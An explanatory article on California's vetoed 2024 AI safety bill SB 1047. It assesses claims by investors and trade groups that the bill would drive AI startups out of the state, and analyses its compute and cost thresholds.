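# Claims that SB 1047 would drive AI startups and investment out of California

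## The bill, its fate and the claim about startups

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. During the debate, venture capital firms, startup founders and trade groups predicted that the bill would drive AI startups and investment out of the state. Wiener answered that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and that it covered their developers wherever they were based.

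The AI models at issue are programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. The computation this takes is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which at first meant models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million worth of computing.

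Few startups train a large model from scratch. They pay for access to someone else's or use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many then adapt the model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on additional data. SB 1047 classed copies and modified versions of a covered model as "derivatives" and required the developer of the original to guard against harm from those as well. Much of the argument about startups was about this requirement. Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would release less if they feared liability for other people's versions, as The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

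### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The shutdown duty covered training runs and the models and derivatives under the developer's own control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

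The bill required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of any of these harms remained.

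The bill also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

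The bill would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to ask whether the customer meant to train one. It would have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have depended on money from a later state budget. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented CalCompute as a help to startups and researchers.

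The bill let the Attorney General, its main enforcer, sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, and a court order to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

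### Amendments, passage and veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly then amended the text five times, on June 5 and 20, July 3, and August 19 and 22. One early change widened the whistleblower protections. An Assembly committee recommended it in June, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google complained publicly that existing law did not cover them.

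The August amendments went much further. Wiener had settled them by August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3, and they entered the bill's text on August 19. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Calvin had an interest in making the bill look mild, but the main changes he listed match the final text.

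| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm or imminent risk | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury, to a new state division | Signed statement to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
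| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| Fine-tuning another developer's covered model | No permanent cost floor | No developer duties below $10 million of computing |
| Details of specific tests | Due before training | Due before release |

A few changes added work. The bill now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, and required auditors to follow binding state rules instead of optional guidance.

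Most of the famous letters against the bill address versions from before these changes. Y Combinator and its founders wrote theirs in June. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, objects to the bill "as currently drafted". The founders' letter, for example, warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The Markup traced that claim to the perjury clause, which concerned lying to the state about a model's design or testing and was removed in August.

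Wiener also sometimes described the bill imprecisely. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quoted a July letter in which he insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work and a catastrophe then occurred. Even the softened final version allowed penalties for an imminent threat, and court orders before anyone was harmed.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and credited this to its research and education institutions, its workforce and its intellectual freedom. He objected that rules based on a model's cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He did not predict in the message that companies would leave.

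### Venture money and the state budget

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension plans, university endowments and wealthy people, and uses it to buy shares in young companies that earn too little to borrow from a bank. The companies sell those shares in rounds, normally for growing amounts. Pre-seed funding is the first outside money and usually comes before there is a product. A seed round follows, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. Rounds of $100 million or more are called megadeals. Most of the companies in a fund return little or nothing, and the fund's profit comes from the few that grow enormously and then list on the stock market or sell themselves to a larger firm. An investor in a five-person company therefore already thinks about the rules it would face if it grew to thousands of employees.

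Those few successes also bring in tax revenue for the state. When Californians sell shares for more than they paid, the state taxes the gain as income, at rates of up to 12.3 percent plus a 1 percent surcharge on income above $1 million. According to *Revenue Estimates* in the 2026–27 Governor's Budget Summary, the personal income tax supplies nearly 60 percent of the General Fund, the state's main account. Over the 20 years to 2023, the top 1 percent of earners paid about 45 percent of that tax on average. Capital gains make up a modest share of it in an ordinary year, but the amount varies widely. They brought the General Fund $36 billion in 2021 and $12.7 billion in 2023. Pay in company stock, which the state counts as wages, also rises and falls with the stock market.

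The AI boom has deepened this dependence since the veto. The May Revision's *Revenue Estimates*, the governor's updated forecast of 2026, put Californians' capital gains for 2025 at $287 billion, the second-highest figure ever. It also named stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as a possible further windfall. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that annual deficits would exceed $30 billion if the market crashed during 2027. California generally can't tax the gain if a founder moves to Texas before selling shares, so the departure of even a few hundred very rich people could cost the state a lot of revenue. This risk explains why a warning about departures carries weight in Sacramento, but it isn't evidence that the warning was correct.

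### The parties and the disputed claim

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored Wiener's bill. San Francisco elected him to Congress in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

His opponents included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Menlo Park venture firm with large holdings in AI companies, and Y Combinator, a San Francisco program that gives very young startups money and training in return for shares. About half of the companies Y Combinator supported were by then AI-related, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an item in Politico's California newsletter. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade group for American venture firms, also opposed him. All three know a great deal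 about how founders and investors choose where to work, but they also stood to lose money if the bill made AI companies less valuable, wherever those companies were.

The large AI developers split over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill.

Opponents put their prediction in several ways. Y Combinator's letter spoke of California's ability to keep its AI talent, and a16z's of a chill on investment. Eight Democratic members of Congress, whose letter to Newsom the Los Angeles Times quoted in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state. These are different events, and evidence for one may say little about another:

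- relocation, in which an existing company moves its headquarters or staff out of California;
- diversion, in which a new company or investment starts somewhere else instead;
- deterrence, in which nobody founds the company, or builds the model, at all;
- withdrawal, in which a company stops offering a product to Californians but carries on elsewhere.

The disputed claim is that SB 1047, had it become law, would have driven AI startups and investment out of California, including startups far too small to train a covered model. For the claim to be true, four conditions must all hold.

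1. The law would have imposed a cost on startups, either directly, because they trained covered models, or indirectly, through the models they build on and the investors they rely on.
2. That cost would have outweighed whatever keeps AI companies in California, such as the research institutions and workforce that Newsom named.
3. A company could have avoided the cost by being somewhere else.
4. Enough founders and investors would have acted on this for the state to lose companies or money that it would otherwise have had.

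Wiener's two replies address the first and third of these conditions. He said that the bill covered hardly any startups and that companies moving to another state would still have had to comply. He also told a Y Combinator audience that people in the technology industry had said everyone would leave if California passed its 2018 privacy law, and that this had not happened.

The bill would have given startups a reason to leave California only if leaving let them avoid its burdens. If the bill had made open-weight models scarcer, a startup that built on those models would have suffered as much in Austin as in San Francisco, so moving would not have helped. That would be deterrence, and a serious objection to the bill, but not a reason to expect an exodus from California. Founders might still have left if they wrongly believed that the bill covered small companies or that moving to Texas would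 put them beyond its reach.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can count the companies it would have driven away. The evidence has to come from the bill's text, from what companies did under comparable laws and taxes, from where AI investment went after September 2024, and from California's experience with SB 53, the narrower law on large AI models that it enacted in 2025.

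## What investors, founders and trade groups predicted

Opponents of SB 1047 published their predictions between May and September 2024, and the bill changed several times before the legislature passed it in late August. Several opponents blamed a provision that Wiener removed in August, such as the perjury clause or the new state regulator, so it matters which version of the bill each prediction was about.

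### Before the August amendments

In a May 8 letter, which the software trade association SIIA (2024) signed and published, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other business groups warned the Senate Appropriations Committee that developers were "likely to move their training activities and other operations outside of California" because the bill would make them send sensitive information to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, without enough protection for it. The groups also expected investment to go to other technology centers. They were responding to the April 30 version of the bill, which had no $100 million floor. It covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or enough computing to perform about as well as one that did.

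Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, but startups became vocal only in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that he and others had first worked with Wiener's office and went public when the changes to the bill disappointed them. He objected most to the perjury clause, because a developer would have to swear to a forecast of a model's dangers before training it, and a jury might judge that forecast ten years later. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* collected similar complaints, including one from a contributor who thought that fear of being held responsible might push AI research out of the state.

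In June, a group of mostly free-market policy organizations, including the International Center for Law & Economics, wrote to Wiener and the legislature. None of them signed on behalf of a startup or an investment firm. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* addressed a newer version of the bill, which had the $100 million floor. The signatories argued that following official guidance and paying fees to the Frontier Model Division would be expensive, and that this "could drive businesses out of California and discourage new startups from forming".

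Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, knew about the $100 million floor but thought it was too vague to protect anyone, since nobody had settled which expenses counted. On June 19, Midha (2024) predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that most startups would therefore "simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". Midha added that the threat of jail or financial ruin would drive AI development "underground or offshore".

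Y Combinator released its letter two days later. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* reported that more than 140 founders had signed it in under 48 hours. The founders warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that they thanked legislators for earlier amendments but said their core concerns remained. They also argued that developers might move because companies outside California would escape the rules. Wiener disputed that those companies would be exempt.

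The large developers were vaguer. Meta wrote in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, as The Markup reported. Neither company predicted in these statements that anyone would move.

On August 2, a16z (2024) said the bill threatened to become "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California". It thought developers would probably build their products elsewhere rather than install a shutdown mechanism that hackers might exploit. As evidence that California was already losing ground, it noted that the state ranked ninth nationally for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. But those figures cover the whole technology industry. AI startups in the Bay Area raised $27.4 billion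 in 2023, more than half the world total, according to Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultants' study that also opposed the bill.

On August 6 the venture industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that compliance work burdens small teams most and would "encourage developers to relocate to other states or nations". Its letter objected in part to text that Wiener had already replaced. It quoted a test for "hazardous capability" from an older version of the bill, while the a16z letter, written four days earlier, quoted the newer wording about critical harm.

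Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups in policy debates, was more cautious. In a letter the same day, it called the amended thresholds an improvement and said that developers "may" prefer to build models outside California or do something else instead. The next day Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter that there was "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

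### After the August amendments

Lofgren and a colleague, Anna Eshoo, acknowledged "great improvements" in the amended bill but still feared that companies would stop releasing open-weight models and that much of the work built around them would move to another jurisdiction (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also addressed the softened bill in a letter of August 21, writing that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". But he described OpenAI in the same letter as a San Francisco company and did not say that it would leave (OpenAI, 2024).

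Other groups wrote that the bill would harm startups but did not predict that startups would leave. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) expressed concern that the bill would deter small businesses from using open-weight models to compete with larger rivals. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which it and its allies sent to legislators on August 23, warned that startups would lose the chance to build on the newest models. In late August, NetChoice (2024), Engine, the R Street Institute and five other groups wrote that unclear rules would discourage investment. They also described California's mix of engineers, universities and entrepreneurs as unequaled anywhere, which, if true, would give companies a strong reason to stay.

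On September 6, after the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its coalition asked Newsom to veto it, saying that it would "drive investment to other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." The coalition had used exactly these words in May, and Wiener's amendments since then, including the $100 million floor, had not changed the forecast. The coalition could argue that no amendment had addressed its basic objection, which was to regulating models instead of their uses. If so, the forecast would apply to almost any law on developing AI models, including much lighter ones.

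NVCA (2024), which had signed the coalition's letter, repeated the sentence about other tech hubs in its own veto request on September 12. That month, an *Open Letter* (2024) to Newsom listed 228 signatories, though at least four people appear twice. They included many founders, three people from a16z and its crypto arm, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. The letter warned of a chilling effect on investment and small businesses, and some signatories added messages saying that startups or people would leave.

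### Five different predictions

These statements contain five predictions, each of which would leave different evidence if it came true. Four are the kinds of event already defined, and the fifth is a loss of tax revenue that would result from them.

| Prediction | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Founders abandon plans, or developers hold back models, and give the law as the reason | Founding and model releases continue at the earlier pace |
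| Diversion | California's share of new AI companies and investment falls after the law passes | California's share holds steady or rises |
| Relocation | AI companies move headquarters or staff out more often than before and cite the law | Few companies move, or those that do have other reasons |
| Withdrawal | A developer offers a model in other states but not in California | Developers release their models in California at the same time as elsewhere |
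| Lost state revenue | Tax from AI workers and investors falls because they have left | That tax keeps pace with the industry's growth |

Engine, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the June coalition all predicted some form of deterrence. Stoica, who also cofounded the software company Databricks, made the only forecast with a deadline. He told The Markup that if the bill passed, open-weight models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. This would have been a poor test of deterrence, because three of the six best open-weight models were already Chinese, by a ranking method Stoica had helped devise, and Chinese developers might have taken the lead without the bill. The forecast also compared countries, so a fall in American releases wouldn't show that any startup had left California.

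**Diversion**, in which founders choose other states over California, was the main prediction of the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition and of NVCA's second letter. It is hard to observe directly, because a founder who chooses New York over San Francisco seldom announces the decision. Investment totals are a poor guide because they can rise in California even as its share falls. In its August letter, NVCA counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, and more than 850 that had raised $31 billion in 2024. These figures are a baseline for measuring a decline, but NVCA didn't say how large a decline it expected.

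**Relocation.** Midha, OpenAI and Encina Advisors predicted most firmly that companies would leave California. None of them named an AI company that would go. a16z named Apple, HP and Tesla, but for earlier decisions to move headquarters or build large facilities in other states. The one specific case came from Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of the AI startup Nous Research, who wrote under the *Open Letter* that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. Ed Choudhry, chief executive of Barricade AI, pleaded with Newsom not to make the company leave, but reported no plans to move.

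**Withdrawal.** Lofgren and a16z both pointed to Europe, where Meta had declined to release an advanced Llama model because of European rules. Meta's decision is a real precedent for a large developer keeping a product out of a market. The a16z letter also mentioned Apple, but the news article it cited concerned a possible delay under the European Union's law on large technology platforms, not its AI rules. Neither Lofgren nor a16z named a company that planned to withhold a model from California. Withdrawal would also have done little to help startups escape the bill's effects, since they would have been among the customers who lost access.

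The only estimate of lost state revenue was small. In a May letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition put the bill's cost to the state in the "tens of millions of dollars", which included the new regulator and CalCompute as well as lost tax revenue. By September the coalition was using the same figure for lost tax revenue alone. Neither letter showed a calculation. Even $99 million would have been less than 1 percent of the tax that California collected on capital gains in 2023. The June coalition and NVCA argued that even a small migration of startups could hurt the state budget, but neither estimated by how much.

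Encina Advisors published larger numbers, but they measured taxes California already collected. Its study put 2023 state income tax at $1.86 billion from one industry, research in the physical, engineering and life sciences other than nanotechnology and biotechnology. That industry includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also many laboratories unrelated to AI. The state would have lost the full $1.86 billion only if it lost all 111,259 of the industry's workers. The study also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent. The $17.6 billion was an early state estimate for 2023, and the state's later figure was $12.7 billion. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), a press release promoting the study, repeated the mistaken percentage.

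### How firm the predictions were

The June coalition, Y Combinator, Engine and Lofgren wrote that companies "could" or "may" leave, or that there was a risk they would. Such statements are nearly impossible to refute, and a single departure would confirm them. They were reasonable warnings for a legislature to consider, but not forecasts of an exodus.

Midha and Encina Advisors used "will" in their predictions, as did the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition and NVCA when writing about investment. OpenAI wrote that the bill "would" cause people to leave. These firmer predictions were not more detailed. Midha came closest to giving a quantity, with "most startups", but set no deadline. Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move, but said the loss was difficult to quantify. When it directly discussed moves to other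 states, it said only that they "could be attractive".

The study argued that startups would be affected because the $100 million floor was unclear and because growing computing power would bring more of them under the bill. Both arguments came from Midha's interview, so the study was not independent support for what a16z was saying. Some of the letters were not independent of each other either. NVCA's August letter shares several phrases with the June coalition's, and where the coalition had warned of "even a marginal shift" of startups, NVCA warned of "even a slight migration". Groups that lobby together often share drafts, which is not improper, but the number of letters overstates how many people had separately worked out what founders would do.

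Some of the most confident language also stopped applying when the provision it addressed was dropped. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a web page by a technology trade group, called the threat of perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California".

### What the authors knew and what they stood to lose

The investors were well placed to know what founders were thinking. a16z held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers and said it worked closely with founders as their companies grew. Venture investors often sit on the boards of the companies they fund, as NVCA told Newsom, so they may hear about a planned move long before the public does. Engine worked with thousands of startups across the country, and Y Combinator's founders were describing their own companies.

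The same connections meant the investors could lose money if the law made AI companies less valuable, and OpenAI faced direct duties as a developer of very large models. But an investor might lose nothing if a company moved to Texas, while California would lose the tax revenue. Warnings of an exodus were therefore a good way to persuade legislators, whether or not relocation was the investors' main fear. Ideology was also a motive. Bloomberg Law found that some of the organizers belonged to "effective accelerationism", a movement whose members think there is no need to fear or regulate AI.

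Their inside knowledge would have counted for more if they had reported it. a16z, NVCA and Engine did not say how many founders had told them they would leave, and none of them cited a survey of founders' plans. Signing Y Combinator's letter against the bill did not show where a founder intended to work if it passed. Y Combinator collected the signatures within two days and could probably have asked the same founders about their plans.

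### Founders who disagreed, and what voters thought

According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic, a San Francisco developer of very large models, told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed the possible harm to the AI industry. It remained worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting duties. Anthropic had its own interests, since a well-funded developer can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small rival, but it would also have had to bear those costs.

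There is less evidence from smaller companies. Bloomberg Law noted that not all startups had come out against the bill, but did not say how many supported it. ITPro spoke to Simon Bain, chief executive of the San Jose company OmniIndex, which had not signed the Y Combinator letter. Bain disliked the bill and wanted regulators to deal with environmental damage and copyright instead. Debrup Ghosh, a manager at the Californian company Synopsys, considered safety rules essential but wanted them written so that they would not slow growth. Neither was reported as planning to leave California.

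In June 2024, 77 percent of likely voters supported the bill in a survey by David Binder Research, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. The firm conducted it for the Center for AI Safety, which the newsletter described as the bill's sponsor. The newsletter gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and answers on a subject so unfamiliar to most voters can depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. The result is some evidence that the bill was popular, but it cannot show whether founders would have left, because most voters have no way of knowing that.

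## Which companies the $100 million threshold covered

SB 1047's main duties fell on whoever trained a covered model, regardless of the company's size, age or total spending. A startup that trained ten models for $20 million each would have had no duties as a developer, while one that spent $150 million on a single model might have had all of them. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that only large laboratories trained models costing more than $100 million. a16z replied in August that startups' training costs often exceeded that figure too. Published estimates of training costs and startup funding can settle most of this disagreement.

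### The two tests

A newly trained model had to meet both of the tests in the California Legislature's final text, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations on cheap chips, for $90 million, would have been exempt. So would a model that cost $120 million but took only 8 × 10^25 operations. (Lower figures applied to a developer that fine-tuned an existing covered model on a very large scale.)

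The cost test counted only computing, not salaries, training data or office rent. Developers had to value the computing at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, roughly what it would cost to rent the chips from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The same price applied to companies that owned their chips and to startups that got discounts or free computing from a partner. Developers made the estimate themselves, without a state agency's approval, but it had to be reasonable.

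From 2026, the $100 million figure would have risen every year with California's consumer price index. The state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations setting the computing threshold by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. It would have had to consider how much computing had gone into covered models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. Any change would have needed approval from the bill's new board. If the agency had missed its deadline, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. The agency would have had no power over the dollar figure, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted, so lowering it would have required a new law.

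Wiener added the $100 million threshold in the June 5 amendments. He explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) that he wanted to avoid covering startups by accident.

Later that month, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, proposed letting the regulator change the computing figure starting in 2027. The committee's staff thought that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous, or that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. They deliberately left the dollar figure to the legislature, and acknowledged that legislators might have to lower it if dangerous models became cheap to train.

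### What 10^26 operations cost

Suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about what an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, achieves in a large training run. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A developer with 100,000 such chips would finish in about 29 days, and one with 10,000 would need more than nine months. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost about $139 million, so a model slightly over 10^26 operations would meet both tests. At less than $1.44 an hour, the cost would fall below $100 million, and the bill would not cover a model that only just passed the computing test.

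This example can be checked against a real model, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost $490 million in computing, at between $1.90 and $2.20 per hour on an H100. That is about $98 million for each 10^26 operations, which is lower than $139 million because the estimate implies that xAI got more operations out of each chip-hour than assumed in the example. With training as efficient as Grok 4's, a model of exactly 10^26 operations would already have cost slightly less than the $100 million threshold in 2025.

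From about then, the cost test would have been the harder of the two to meet, and falling prices would have made it harder every year. If computing prices fell by a quarter each year, 10^26 operations would cost about $31 million after four years. A developer would then need more than three times as many operations to reach $100 million, and the threshold itself would also have risen with inflation.

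### Whether anyone could say what training costs

The free-market groups that wrote to Wiener in June objected, much as Midha had, that the cost of a training run isn't always easy to determine. The bill already partly addressed this by counting only computing costs and specifying the price and date to use.

Developers run many small experiments before the main training run, restart it after failures, and train the model further once it is finished, but the bill didn't specify which of these counted toward the total. It also didn't specify whether the average market price meant the price of chips rented by the hour or under a long contract, which is usually cheaper. For a model near the threshold, these details could have determined whether the law applied. In the example above, $1.40 an hour gives a cost of $97 million, and $1.50 gives $104 million.

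Few startups were close to the $100 million threshold, however. One that spent $10 million on its largest model would have had to overestimate the cost by more than ten times to reach it. How a company estimates the cost may also matter less than the groups feared. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4 from rental prices and, separately, from the wear on purchased chips plus electricity, and both methods gave a central estimate of $490 million.

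The groups also expected the Frontier Model Division to search companies' financial records for hidden covered models. Wiener dropped the division from the bill in August. The Attorney General could still have challenged an unreasonable estimate in court, but would have had less reason to inspect companies plainly below the $100 million threshold.

Their last objection was that a company that crossed the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later, when computing was cheaper, would escape. "In perpetuity" was an exaggeration. The duties were attached to the model, and the yearly compliance statements ended once the developer withdrew it from use, although the developer had to keep its records for another five years. The objection was correct that the later competitor would escape. That is a fair criticism of the bill as a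 safety measure, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when computing gets cheaper. But it was an advantage for startups, since the richest developers usually reach a given scale first and smaller companies follow when prices have fallen.

### a16z's argument that startups would cross the line

In its August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z wrote that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". As evidence, it said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

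A startup spends only part of the money it raises on any one training run. The rest goes to staff, data, serving customers and training other models, usually over a year or more. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by the summer of 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models in the world. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the computing threshold.

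The list also included models from two other well-funded startups. Inflection AI trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold, and the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with about a fifth of the threshold. These companies were among the few startups in the world that trained models on this scale. a16z named no startup whose model had cost $100 million.

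It named three large models as already exceeding 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and developers had trained all three from scratch. The threshold for models trained from scratch was 10^26 operations, which none of the three reached. a16z expected the number of covered models to "at least triple within the year", but there were no known covered models at the time. Over the next year the number rose to two or three, all from companies that had raised billions of dollars.

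a16z also noted that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer using 10^24 operations to train a model would reach 10^26 in a little over three years. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Most of that growth in training compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that spending on hardware for the largest training run had grown about threefold a year, while the compute used in such runs had grown 4.6-fold. Better chips and longer runs explain the rest. A startup that can't raise more money and keeps its training budget at $5 million gets more compute each year but comes no closer to the $100 million threshold.

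a16z therefore drew the wrong conclusion from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It wrote that because of this trend the bill would almost certainly soon cover many startups. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted computers so slow by today's standards that the same rules would catch a smartphone. The comparison would have been a good objection to the spring versions of SB 1047, which, like the export controls, had no price test. After June 5, cheaper computing made it easier to stay outside the law.

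Another of a16z's figures was the number of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023. But 10^23 operations is a thousandth of the bill's computing threshold and costs about $139,000 at the prices in the example above. The increase shows that many more developers could afford to train a small model, but it is weak evidence of who would soon spend $100 million.

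The best support for a16z's view comes from Epoch AI's projections. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It warned that a threshold fixed at that level could become hard to operate within a few years. These projections are based only on computing, not cost, so they include many models that would cost less than $100 million to train by then. There could also be fewer developers than models, since one developer may train several.

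The number of startups the bill would eventually have covered depends on how widely investors spread their money. In the highest of Epoch AI's three scenarios, developers train more than 50 models close to the largest size in 2030, and some of those developers would probably be young companies. In the lowest, only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. Computing also does not always grow at a steady rate. Each of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 did not follow that pattern in 2025.

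a16z's remaining worry was that from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds with no "requirements or guardrails". This was wrong for newly trained models. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed conditions on that power, including that the new definition had to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The $100 million limit was a stronger protection. Even if the regulator had cut the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the level the European Union uses for its strictest rules on AI models, the bill would not have covered a startup that spent $14 million on a model of that size.

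a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, where no dollar limit would have restrained the regulator after 2027. Wiener fixed this in August. Another change slightly widened the discretion that a16z objected to. The June draft aimed the regulator at models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, and the final text said only "significant risk", which gave the agency more room to lower the computing figure. It still could not have touched the dollar figure. A future legislature could have, and investors who plan ten years ahead may reasonably have worried about that, but it could also have passed a new law if SB 1047 had never existed.

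### Developers over the line in 2024 and now

When Newsom vetoed the bill, no known model was large enough for it to cover. Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had taken 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), updated in October, also listed no model trained with that much compute and projected that the largest models would pass that level in 2024 or 2025.

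Existing models were closer to the bill's computing threshold than legislators had heard. According to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the required 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI later estimated that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced in December 2023, used half. The first model that Epoch AI put above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, less than five months after the veto.

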